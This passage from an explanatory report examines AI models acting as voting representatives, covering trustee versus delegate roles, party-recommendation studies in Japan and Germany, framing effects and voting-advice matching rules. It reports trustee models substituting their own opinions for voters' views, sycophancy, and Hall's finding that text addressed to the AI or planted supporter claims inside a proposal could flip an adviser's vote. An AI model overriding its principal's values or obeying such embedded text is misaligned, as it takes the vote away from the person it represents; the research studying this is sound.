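Leaving out sex or education made the totals fairer because Claude's errors cancelled out better within each group, but its accuracy for individuals barely changed, at about 85%. None of the profiles contained a position on any policy, so to help the people it still gets wrong, the system would have to ask about their views.

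### The arguments for a trustee and for a delegate

In all these cases the model's opinions or assumptions got in by accident, whereas a trustee uses its own judgement on purpose. The classic defence of this is Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, which Fulay and colleagues quote in *From Delegates to Trustees*. Burke said that a representative owes his constituents his judgement as well as his work, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

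The argument applies quite well to AI. An AI representative can read the whole housing bond and compare it with similar bonds elsewhere, while the voter may have seen one leaflet. If it only repeats her first reaction, that reading is wasted. Fulay and colleagues connect this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users instead of telling them the truth. A delegate that faithfully votes on a mistaken belief has much the same fault. Some voters may also welcome the model's judgement. Scott Alexander asked Claude for advice that ignored his beliefs, and he preferred three of the four changes it proposed.

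The case for a delegate starts from the idea that the vote belongs to the voter, whether or not she has studied the measure. If her representative can overrule her whenever it thinks it knows better, she has in effect lost her vote. Even James Madison, who defended representative government, warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm."

An AI trustee also differs from Burke in ways that make it more dangerous. Burke was one member of a parliament where many others disagreed with him, and his constituents could vote him out. One AI model could act for millions of people at once, and if it misjudged the bond, its error would push all their votes in the same direction. Fulay and colleagues warn that trustees could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models.

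A delegate is also easier to check, because when a trustee disagrees with the voter, its makers can always claim that she would agree if she knew more.

### Scoring what is good for the voter

To see how much the choice of role matters, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 Independents). They drew up ten contested policies, such as increasing immigration or raising the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree: cutting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping trade free, adding fluoride to water, and requiring vaccination for school. They worded each policy in two opposite ways.

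The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. They first asked each model whether it would support each policy itself, and used its answers as the model default. For the delegate role, the model predicted how the person in the biography would vote. For the trustee role, it rated how good a yes and a no would each be for that person, from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

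The researchers used two formulas. In the first, the model gives a score $u_t$ for each of six five-year periods, and the formula discounts later periods:

$$U(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^t u_t$$

In the second, the model gives one score for the short term and one for the long term:

$$U(\alpha)=\alpha\,u_{\text{short}}+(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

In both cases, the trustee votes yes if the total for yes is higher than the total for no. But $\alpha$ has opposite meanings in the two formulas. In the first, a high $\alpha$ gives more weight to the future, and at 1 all thirty years count equally. In the second, a high $\alpha$ gives more weight to the present, and at 1 the long term doesn't count at all. The paper's charts average both methods along a single scale of $\alpha$, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale for one of them.

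One of the paper's examples shows how $\alpha$ can decide a vote. Maria, a fictional Republican who cares for her elderly parents, is considering universal healthcare. Claude scored a yes vote at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. By the second formula, a yes is worth $70-15\alpha$ and a no is worth $50+25\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Yes | No | Trustee's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
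| 0.3 (mostly long term) | 65.5 | 57.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | No, because a yes needs the higher total |
| 0.7 (mostly short term) | 59.5 | 67.5 | No |

As a delegate, Claude predicted that Maria would vote no, but its vote as a trustee depends on a number she didn't choose.

In the first formula, raising $\alpha$ can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model scores a yes vote on the housing bond at 40 for the first five years, 50 for the next five and 70 for each later five-year period, and scores a no vote at 60 throughout. The no vote wins by about 118 to 98 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but the yes vote wins by 370 to 360 when $\alpha$ is 1.

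On the contested policies, trustees that gave the most weight to the long term matched the model's default vote much more often, as the table shows.

| Model | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for increasing immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%. Claude Sonnet's figure rose less, from 59% to 77%. On policies where experts agree, most trustees moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which became less aligned with experts on average because its scores on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

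The shifts were very uneven across voters. For contested policies, the match with the default changed as follows:

| Invented voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Weighting the three political groups by their size gives an overall rise of about 14 points, and Republicans account for slightly more than all of it. The weighted average would partly predict this, because the defaults were mostly liberal and Republicans had the furthest to move. But Democrats moved slightly away from the defaults, which a simple pull towards them can't explain, so the trustee scores must have reflected something else too.

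The paper's second example is Margaret, an invented Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote at 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, and a no vote at 50 and 40. Yes scores higher over both periods, so the trustee would recommend it at any value of $\alpha$.

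Margaret's vote changed because the model stopped predicting what she believes and started estimating what would benefit her. Its reasons for the scores mention her money and health but not her belief in self-reliance. A trustee of this kind will tend to overrule people who oppose, on principle, something that would help them financially. That may be why low-income and Republican voters shifted most, though the study didn't test this explanation.

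### What invented voters can't show

GPT-4o made Margaret up, and the delegate's "no" is its guess at how she would vote, so there is no real vote to compare it with. When support for immigration rises from 59% with the delegate to 92% with the trustee, the study can measure the drift between them. It can't measure error, because nobody knows which figure is closer to what these people would want. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with real people.

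Agreement with the experts doesn't show that a trustee followed the evidence, because the models' default opinions already matched the experts on almost all of those policies. (Claude Sonnet rejected one wording of the statement in favour of genetically modified food.) A trustee that merely followed its own opinions would also move towards the experts. To tell the two apart, researchers would need policies on which the model and the experts disagree.

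The defaults weren't always coherent either. Claude Sonnet's default was to oppose both raising the minimum wage and keeping or lowering it. GPT-4o mini's default was to support both hiring that considers race and gender and hiring on merit alone. In such cases, the model's apparent opinion depends partly on how the question is phrased.

The two larger models drifted more than the two smaller ones on contested policies. Today's far more capable models might drift further, but two pairs of old models are too few to establish a trend. To test this directly, researchers could record real people's votes on a measure, give them a month to study it, and record their votes again. If trustees predicted the second vote better than delegates did, that would support Burke's case. If they predicted it no better, the drift would look like the model's opinions replacing the voter's.

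### Keep the values, check the facts

Andrew Hall, who helped run the Stanford class test, looks for a position between the two roles. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, he rejects both what he calls the "Enlightened Absolutist", an AI that puts its own judgment above the voter's and reshapes her priorities, and the sycophant that confirms whatever she believes. He proposes an AI that accepts the voter's stated values but challenges factual claims, including those made by candidates.

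Suppose the housing voter opposes the bond because she thinks it would cost her $400 a year, when the real figure is $120. She has also said she would accept up to $200 for that many flats. Correcting the figure changes her vote from no to yes without changing her values. But if she opposes the bond because she thinks a city shouldn't borrow to build homes, the advisor has no fact to correct. It can tell her what she would be giving up, but should then recommend a no.

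Hall thinks current chatbots do too little of this checking. When he asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional race in Florida, it declined to recommend anyone, explained the election and offered to compare the parties with his values. He found this thoughtful but not very helpful. If a candidate claimed to care about affordability, GPT-5.4 repeated the claim without checking the candidate's voting record or whether the candidate's policies would work. This benefits campaigns that already publish material for chatbots to find.

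He also wants an advisor to admit when it doesn't know enough. A conversation in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) comes close. ChatGPT told Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could examine candidates by criteria he chose. When he asked about immigration, it said that one Democratic candidate had published little on the subject and that it had not filled the gap with generic Democratic positions.

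Hall's rule that an advisor should take values "as declared, not inferred" is harder to follow. It would rule out "the Kelsey Piper view" that Claude built for Alexander, and it would leave a representative with nothing to say about any subject its principal hadn't mentioned. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that most voters haven't thought through all the issues, so an advisor should ask about the policies on which the candidates differ. That would fit Hall's rule, because the answers would be declared. If the voter doesn't want more questions, the representative could still guess, as long as it tells her which part is a guess.

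Separating facts from values can also let the model's opinions back in. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta and other technology companies, rightly gives "do tax cuts pay for themselves?" as an example of a testable question, but somebody has to decide which claims to test. In the Convovo study, GPT looked up healthcare and abortion while Grok looked up immigration and crime. An advisor that checked only one party's claims could push voters towards its default position without changing any of their declared values. To detect this, a tester could give the advisor equally false claims from both sides and count how many it corrects from each side.

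## How the model reads the proposal

Checking a candidate's claims is part of working out what a proposal would do or where a party stands. If the model gets this wrong, even a perfect profile can lead to the wrong vote. The housing voter would accept up to $200 a year in extra tax, and the bond would cost her $120. If the model estimates the cost at $240, it will recommend voting no.

### From legal text to consequences

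The model first needs sources. The voter may paste in the measure, or the model may search the web and find a mixture of legal text, news reports and campaign pages. Designers can narrow the range of sources. Wahl.Chat, a German site described in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), uses the parties' election programmes to answer questions and adds information from the web. A programme is good evidence of what a party promises, but not of whether the promise would work.

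The model then summarises what it has found. For a ballot measure, the summary has to state correctly what a yes vote would do, because a yes vote on repealing a rent cap is a vote against the cap. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ceron and colleagues, who reworded statements from voting-advice sites. Larger models handled the rewordings better than smaller ones, but rewordings that reversed a statement's meaning still caused problems.

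Next, the model has to estimate the effects. Suppose the city borrows the $200 million for 30 years at 4% interest. The yearly repayment is

$$\$200\text{ million}\times\frac{0.04}{1-1.04^{-30}}\approx\$11.6\text{ million}$$

That is about $120 for each of the 96,000 households. But a property tax depends on a home's value, so a voter whose home is worth twice the average would pay about $240, which is over her limit. The right recommendation then depends on the value of her home, which appears in neither the measure nor a profile of her political views.

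Finally, the model has to separate facts from the sponsors' claims. Supporters of the bond could truthfully advertise its cost per household as 33 cents a day, and opponents could describe the same cost as $3,600 over 30 years. But "This bond will end homelessness" is a prediction by people who want it to pass. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and kept only the clauses that propose an action because the preambles often contain persuasive language. An AI representative could do the same, though it might lose background that the voter needs.

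### Party advice in Japan

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested how models match voters to parties during Japan's snap election of February 2026. Posing as invented voters, they asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of eleven parties to support, and told the models to search the web. Each voter's profile gave their gender, their region, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. In 24 of every 25 profiles, the voter also gave an opinion on one policy and called that policy the most important. They sent 1,100 different profiles to each model once a day for five to seven days, for a total of 36,300.

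Miyazaki and Hall report that a single policy opinion moved recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographics moved them by 0.5 to 7. The effect of an opinion on a particular party could fall outside the 50-to-98-point range. For instance, opposing changes to the constitution raised the likelihood of a Communist recommendation by 37 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 98 points with one version of Grok. Each voter also gave only one opinion, so the models had little other information to use. Still, it is reassuring that they relied much more on voters' stated opinions than on their demographics.

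Surprisingly, the models steered people with left-leaning opinions toward the Communist Party. The table compares the models' recommendations with the parties' answers to a questionnaire from the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. The last four columns show how many percentage points more likely the models were to recommend the Communist Party to these voters than to a voter who gave no opinion.

| Voter's opinion | Other parties that gave the same answer as the Communists | GPT-4o Mini (from 2024) | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast (web only) |
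|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 6 | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Keep the constitution as it is | 2 | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | 5 | +9 | +48 | +44 | +28 |
| Cut the sales tax on food | 5 | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 |

Seven parties, including the far-right Sanseito, favoured a ban on corporate donations, but Grok recommended the Communists to almost every voter who wanted one. The tax row shows that left-leaning opinions didn't always lead to that recommendation.

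The Communist Party is a correct match on donations, but so are six other parties, and the voter has said nothing that would help to choose between them. A careful representative would ask another question or name all seven. By naming one, the model adds a preference that the voter never expressed. Something similar may happen elsewhere. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) found that Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD to Germans about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did.

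On social insurance, the parties' recorded answers gave the models no reason to pick one party over another. The newspaper asked whether they would raise contributions or cut benefits, and all ten that replied chose "neither". Yet the four newer models were 76 to 96 points more likely to recommend the Communists to voters who opposed lower premiums and wanted contributions based on ability to pay. The parties may differ on the statement given to voters, since it didn't match the newspaper's question exactly.

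### Was the open newspaper the cause?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which news sources the models could access. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, *Akahata*, on a free and open website, while major Japanese newspapers have technical barriers against AI companies' web crawlers. The models might therefore rely on the party's account of events and treat it as independent reporting.

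Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The party's website was the second most cited site for both GPT-5 Mini and the version of Grok that searched only the web. In 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, party websites were the largest group of sources. The researchers also had four models label 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times each. The models labelled the newspapers and broadcasters as news almost every time, but they also gave that label to some party pages, in a few cases nearly always. Miyazaki and Hall concede that *Akahata* is a borderline case because it has a masthead and signed editorials and reports the news much as other papers do.

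This evidence doesn't show that the party's pages changed the recommendations, because a model can cite a page that merely supports a choice it would have made anyway. Grok's citations also fit the explanation badly. The barriers hadn't kept its web-only version from using national newspapers, which were the largest group of sources in 48% of its answers, yet it favoured the Communists more strongly than most of the other models. Gemini's citations can't help to explain its recommendations, because only 0.1% of its answers included links.

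The most useful evidence comes from the researchers' own follow-up. In March, they repeated the test with web search switched off. Left-leaning opinions still led to more Communist recommendations in all four models they retested. The effect became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it stayed the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. They also tested four newer models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer almost every time without search. For the other three, search made little difference:

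| Model | Increase with search | Increase without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

Each figure comes from only 100 profiles, four of them without an opinion, so the small differences mean little. But the effect did not shrink sharply without live access to *Akahata*, which suggests that this access was not the main cause. In their appendix, Miyazaki and Hall suggest that the pattern reflects "a structural feature of these models".

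In one comparison, the researchers kept the model the same but changed its sources, letting a second version of Grok search posts on X as well as the web. Overall, this lowered the Communists' share of recommendations by 1 point and raised that of Reiwa, another left-wing party, by 1.9 points.

The study therefore shows that the models favoured one of several parties that fitted, but not why. Search probably strengthened the effect in two of the models. *Akahata* could also have influenced all of them through their training data. Or the models may link the Communists with these issues because the party talks about them more than its rivals do. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes the results as "driven by which sources models can access", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A direct test would give a model a fixed set of pages, leave out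 the party's pages in half of the runs, and compare the recommendations.

### Hall's shareholder tests

Hall has also tested how models read shareholder proposals. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he describes a representative that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and used a profile he had written with Claude's help. The profile recorded that he values transparency, distrusts concentrated power and dislikes proposals that put ideology before evidence. He gave the representative a proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems.

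The proposal was a hard case because it called for a new report, which would increase transparency, but Hall considered it ideological. The representative recommended voting no, as he wanted, and gave the reasons he would have given. The result is encouraging, but a coin flip would also have matched him half the time, and he doesn't mention recording his vote beforehand. Hall also found that text addressed to the AI rather than to human readers could change the representative's vote.

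Hall then built an adviser on Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate ISS, one of the two dominant proxy advisers that JPMorgan's Proxy IQ is meant to replace. He described ISS's principles in the prompt, such as holding boards accountable and linking executives' pay to performance. With the right prompt, the adviser agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals.

That means at least 32 matches. Exactly 32 would be consistent with a long-run agreement rate anywhere from about 77% to 98%. At the lower end, the adviser would get nearly one proposal in four wrong.

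The phrase "with the right prompt" adds to the uncertainty, because Hall may have tried several prompts and reported the best. A prompt with a true agreement rate of 85% would match at least 32 of 35 proposals about 21% of the time. If he had tried five such prompts and their errors were independent, at least one would have reached 32 about 69% of the time. He doesn't report how many he tried. He would need to test the chosen prompt on new proposals to estimate its true agreement rate.

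There are two more reasons for caution. The proposals came from recent years, so the model may have seen some of ISS's recommendations in its training data. Hall also doesn't report how often ISS voted yes or no, so readers can't compare the adviser with one that always gives the more common answer.

Small changes to the instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how often the adviser agreed with ISS. The two phrases describe different goals, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but whoever writes the prompt influences the votes. If an investor says only that companies should be "responsible", and a developer turns this into one of those phrases, the developer has made a choice that the investor should have made.

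Finally, Hall tried to change the adviser's recommendations by rewriting proposals. A model without the ISS instructions was fairly easy to sway. The ISS adviser was much harder to sway, but Hall succeeded with a proposal that Disney publish a quantitative report on its diversity efforts. ISS had opposed the proposal, and so did the adviser at first, on the grounds that it interfered with the running of the company. The adviser switched to yes after Hall added claims that the subject was a priority for large investors and that major asset managers supported such ideas.

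The additions didn't change what Disney would have to do, and Hall admits they would look out of place in a real proposal. One success after several attempts shows that a model can treat a claim about who supports a proposal as a reason to support it, even when the objection was about something else. It doesn't show how often this would work.

### The same policy in different words

Campaigns can influence a model with ordinary political vocabulary, without inventing supporters. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contested issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each question had two versions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of the pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2%.

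A representative that switches this often can't be fully faithful. If the voter's own view stays the same, only one of the two answers can match it. With $r$ as the share of pairs in which the representative switches, its average agreement rate over both wordings is at most

$$1-\frac{r}{2}$$

The limit is about 92% for a rate of 16.9%, and about 98% for a rate of 4.2%. This is before any other error.

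The averages combine very different rates across models and answer formats. When the models had to choose from a five-point scale, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. The open-weight models switched in 24% of pairs on the scale but in only 9.8% when they answered in their own words. The 9.8% figure is less certain because other models judged which side each answer took, and the rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge.

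Questions with a built-in assumption had an even larger effect. One question about immigration might begin with the pressure on public services and another with the benefits for economic growth. Across the ten models, opposite assumptions moved answers 1.14 points apart on the five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. But an assumption adds a claim about the world, so a model may have a good reason to respond to it. Even loaded terms aren't perfect synonyms, since "illegal" draws attention to the law in a way that "undocumented" doesn't.

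Translating a proposal comes closer to changing only its wording. For each national referendum, the Swiss government publishes a booklet for voters in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine models the booklets for 48 referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. The main results cover eight of the models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused too often to be included. Barmettler also compared the booklet's short summary with two longer versions, the fuller of which contained the arguments on both sides.

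| What changed | Most consistent model | Least consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the summary | Same vote in 98% of referendums (GPT-5.4) | Same vote in 50% (Mistral Large) |
| Amount of the booklet provided | Same vote in 96% | Same vote in 81% |

Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 94% of the referendums in Italian but only 54% in French, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed their votes between languages. For a Swiss voter, the choice of model could therefore matter more than the choice of language.

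Longer texts usually made little difference. This could mean that the summaries contain what matters, or that the models make little use of the details. Grok 4.20 was an exception, voting yes on 6% of the referendums when it read the summary and on 25% when it read the full text. The second figure excludes the votes on which it refused to answer.

The Swiss test also shows why models' answers to general questions are a poor guide to how they will treat an actual proposal. On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, because the questionnaire allowed "rather yes" and "rather no". Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the models support progressive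 principles but become more cautious when a proposal states the costs.

All these tests measured the models' own opinions, without a principal's profile. A profile might make the answers steadier. Hall's ISS adviser was harder to sway than the model without instructions, which supports this, but he gives no figures. To measure the effect, researchers could give a representative a real voter's profile, reword the measures on the ballot, and see how often its recommendations change.

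Overall results can also look stable when individual votes are not. Chen and colleagues found that rewording their prompts didn't change the general political leanings of the models in their parliamentary study, but a voter deciding on a single measure needs the answer on that measure to be stable.

### Better sources, checks and warnings

Free Systems proposes that election commissions or nonpartisan organisations publish the parties' positions in a standard format that AI systems can read. European voting-advice sites already collect such data. With this data, a model could identify the seven Japanese parties that wanted to ban corporate donations, and would have less need to rely on whichever party had the most accessible website. News publishers could also license their reporting to AI companies, so models can read independent coverage as well as the parties' own material.

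Structured data wouldn't help a model when parties take no side, as with the Japanese parties that answered "neither" on social insurance. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* warns that candidates can also misreport their positions, and that seemingly small choices about how to weight and compare answers can substantially change a site's recommendations. A voter should therefore be able to see when several parties are tied, or nearly tied, before the system picks one.

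For ballot measures and shareholder proposals, Hall recommends detailed instructions that direct the model to what a proposal requires and away from claims about who supports it. With the Disney proposal, the model would first list what the company would have to do. It would then look for independent evidence of the investors' support and label the claim as unconfirmed if it found none. The model doesn't have to ignore endorsements altogether. If the housing voter trusts her local tenants' union, its support is relevant to her, but her profile should include that trust and the model should check that the endorsement is real.

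Giving a model more information doesn't reliably stop a proposal's wording from swaying it. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes described either as lives saved or as lives lost. They could open up to four of seven cards with further information. The extra information reduced the effect of the wording in most models, but the researchers could conclude that the remaining effect was under 10 percentage points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. The wording still swayed the model in 10 combinations, and the other 6 were inconclusive.

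Hall also wants tools that warn people when a small change in wording would reverse a recommendation. A representative could rewrite the proposal in several ways, judge each version separately and show the voter any disagreement. If a fifth of the reasonable wordings would reverse the answer, a check of five randomly chosen versions would miss the problem about 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), and a check of ten would miss it about 11% of the time. The rewrites also need checking, because one might drop an exemption or change what a yes vote means.

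An ordinary accuracy test could miss the problem. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, varying the questions' built-in assumptions while keeping the evidence the same. Models could score well on average and still almost never answer consistently across all versions of a question.

This kind of warning catches only errors that depend on the wording. If the model has the wrong value for the voter's home, it will calculate the same wrong tax of $240 from every version of the bond measure and recommend voting no each time. She can catch that mistake only if the representative shows her the $240 and how it calculated that figure.

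## Applying the profile to the proposal

A representative that has an accurate profile of the housing voter's views and has read the bond correctly still can't recommend a vote. The bond would fund homes, which she wants, through taxes, which she dislikes. The representative must first decide which of her values the bond affects, how much each one counts, and what to do when they conflict.

### A rule she can check

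A weighted sum makes these decisions visible. For each value $j$, the representative writes down a weight $w_j$ for how much she cares, a direction $d_j$ (+1 if she wants more of something, −1 if she wants less) and an estimate $e_j$ of how far the measure would raise or lower it. It recommends a yes if

$$\sum_j w_j d_j e_j > 0$$

Suppose housing has a weight of 3 and the bond's effect on it is +0.4, while taxes have a weight of 2 and would rise by 0.8. The first row of the table shows the result, and each of the other two rows changes one number.

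| Case | Housing | Taxes | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct numbers | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | −0.4 | No |
| Housing weight set at 5 | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | −1.6 | +0.4 | Yes |
| Housing effect set at 0.6 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | −1.6 | +0.2 | Yes |

In the second row, the model has overestimated how much she cares about housing, as Claude did with Scott Alexander. In the third, it has relied on a sponsor's claim about how many homes the bond would pay for. The two errors look the same to her because either way she gets a yes and is probably told that she supports housing. She can correct the weight on housing herself, but she would need evidence about the bond to correct its estimated effect.

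A second measure can separate the two errors, because a wrong weight distorts every housing measure she votes on, while a false claim distorts only the measure it describes. Suppose another bond would raise housing by 0.3 and taxes by 0.6, and nobody has exaggerated its benefits. The correct weights give 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, a no vote, but a housing weight of 5 gives 1.5 − 1.2 = +0.3, a yes vote.

Few people could say whether their weight for housing should be 3 or 5, but only the ratio between the weights affects the vote. The representative recommends a yes on the first bond if housing counts more than twice as much as taxes, so it can ask her whether she would pay this much tax for this many flats.

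The total also depends on which values the profile lists. If the profile also contains "lower rents", with a weight of 2 and an effect of 0.3, the total for the first bond rises from −0.4 to +0.2, and the recommended vote becomes yes. But she may want more housing because it would lower rents, and then the sum counts the same wish twice. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* describes the same problem in questionnaires, where asking a question and then its opposite doubles the question's weight.

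A weighted sum also allows a large enough gain on one issue to make up for any loss on another. She would accept at most $200 a year in extra tax, but in the sum a large enough gain in housing outweighs any tax bill. The representative therefore has to check her limits before it calculates the sum. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* proposes something similar for voting-advice sites, with voters marking some questions as deal-breakers and candidates ranked first by how many of these they fail. Removing every candidate who fails a deal-breaker could leave a voter with no candidates.

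A developer could have the model fill in the numbers and an ordinary program do the arithmetic, so that the voter can see each number and change it. The numbers might still be wrong, but if the total were close to zero, she would at least know that the recommendation could easily have gone the other way.

### How voting-advice sites match voters to parties

Voting-advice sites have long used explicit rules of this kind. The best-known German site is the Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, explains that the site presents 30 to 40 propositions before each major election. The site compares the voter's answers with each party's and ranks the parties by percentage match.

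The usual method is to measure the distance between the voter and each party $p$:

$$D_p=\sum_k w_k\,|x_k-z_{pk}|$$

Here $x_k$ is the voter's answer to question $k$, $z_{pk}$ is the party's answer, and $w_k$ is the weight of the question. The site recommends the party with the smallest distance.

Voting advice sites measure the distance between a voter and a party in different ways. According to *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, the Wahl-O-Mat adds up the differences between their answers, Switzerland's Smartvote squares the differences first, and the Dutch StemWijzer counts identical answers. These rules can give the same voter different matches. Suppose she answers yes (100) to three questions. Party A answers yes, yes and no (100, 100, 0), while Party B answers "rather yes", "rather yes" and "rather no" (75, 75, 25). Party A is the better match if the site adds up the differences or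 counts identical answers, but Party B is the better match if it squares the differences.

| Rule | Party A | Party B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count identical answers | 2 | 0 | A |
| Add the differences | 100 | 125 | A |
| Square the differences, add them and take the square root | 100 | 83 | B |

Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones, which helps parties that avoid extreme answers. In simulations with Smartvote data from the 2023 Swiss election, parties could gain up to 248% more recommendations by having all their candidates soften their answers, for example from "yes" to "rather yes". Changing the matching rule raised a party's recommendations by up to 105%, and choosing the questions that suited it best raised them by up to 261%. The researchers don't claim that anybody has manipulated the site.

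The weights are also a design choice. A Smartvote user can mark a question as more important, which doubles its weight. But Smartvote applies the weight before squaring, so the question counts four times as much in the sum. The site publishes the numbers on a separate page rather than beside the questions. In the simulations, stronger weights favoured parties on the left and right, and weaker ones favoured the centre.

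The distance assigned between "agree" and "strongly agree" can decide which candidate ranks first. *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen et al., 2026) examines the Kandidattest, a Danish site that treats every step on its answer scale as equal and hides the neutral option in the middle. For example, if a voter agrees with three statements, a candidate who strongly agrees with all three is three steps away. A second candidate who agrees with two and disagrees with the third is two steps away, counting the hidden neutral position. The site would rank the second candidate higher, even though she is the only one who opposes the voter on any statement. If the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" were half as long, the first candidate would be 1.5 steps away and would rank higher.

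Knudsen and colleagues tried different lengths for that step on simulated voters, because the site keeps no record of real users' answers. They created the voters by randomly changing some of the answers of 858 real candidates.

| Length of the step | Voters whose top candidate changed | Voters whose top party changed |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 28.2% | 16.6% |
| Double | 37.7% | 21.9% |

Some of these changes only created or broke a tie for first place. Still, nobody knows which length is right, and about 62% of eligible Danish voters used a site of this kind in 2022.

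### Gemini advises 6,022 Germans

A chatbot can do the same job without a published rule. Atkinson and Saproza tested one on 6,022 people who answered a survey after voting in Germany's 2025 federal election. The survey recorded each person's position, from 1 to 11, on three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth. It also asked how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash in tables of 20 people and told it to name the party each person should vote for.

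The researchers compared Gemini's choices with the distance rule. Its weights came from people's own importance ratings, and the positions of seven parties came from a 2024 survey of political experts. The researchers also measured how far each person was from the party they had actually voted for.

By this measure, Gemini's advice would have helped most of the people whose vote it would have changed. For just over half of the respondents, Gemini named a party closer to their views than the one they had chosen. For just over a third it named the same party, and for just over 12% it named one further away. The average gain was like moving about 1.5 points closer to the party on one issue of the highest importance. The people least interested in politics gained 43% more than the most interested, and the least educated gained 32% more than the most educated. Voting-advice sites mainly attract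 educated people who already follow politics, so a chatbot might reach the voters these sites miss.

But Gemini's choices were also skewed. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents. The distance rule chose the AfD for 19%, and just under 15% said they had voted for it. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to less than 2%, compared with 5% under the rule. It hardly ever chose the BSW, a small party that is hard to place on the left-right scale.

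When Gemini's recommendation differed from the rule's, it was usually still for a party in the same political camp. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people whom the rule had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and most of the recommendations that Die Linke lost went to the Social Democrats. The difference still matters to a conservative who would never vote for the AfD.

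Gemini and the rule disagreed about 32% of respondents. Chance explains only part of this. When the researchers repeated the test, Gemini gave 85% of people the same party, and the rule disagreed with 33% of its choices. Even if both of Gemini's answers disagreed with the rule for everyone whose party changed, those people would account for only 15 percentage points, so more than half of the disagreement must come from people who got the same party both times. Each party's share of the recommendations also barely changed, so the AfD's surplus wasn't due to chance.

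The paper is unclear about what data Gemini received. One passage lists people's actual votes among the columns of the uploaded tables, while another says that Gemini received only their preferences and priorities. Gemini's recommendations matched the actual votes in only about a third of cases, so even if it had that column, it can't have relied on it much. The prompt also labels the tax scale in the opposite direction from the paper's list of survey questions. A footnote says the researchers reversed this scale. They presumably did so before the upload, since otherwise Gemini would have read every answer on taxes backwards.

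### Why the AfD?

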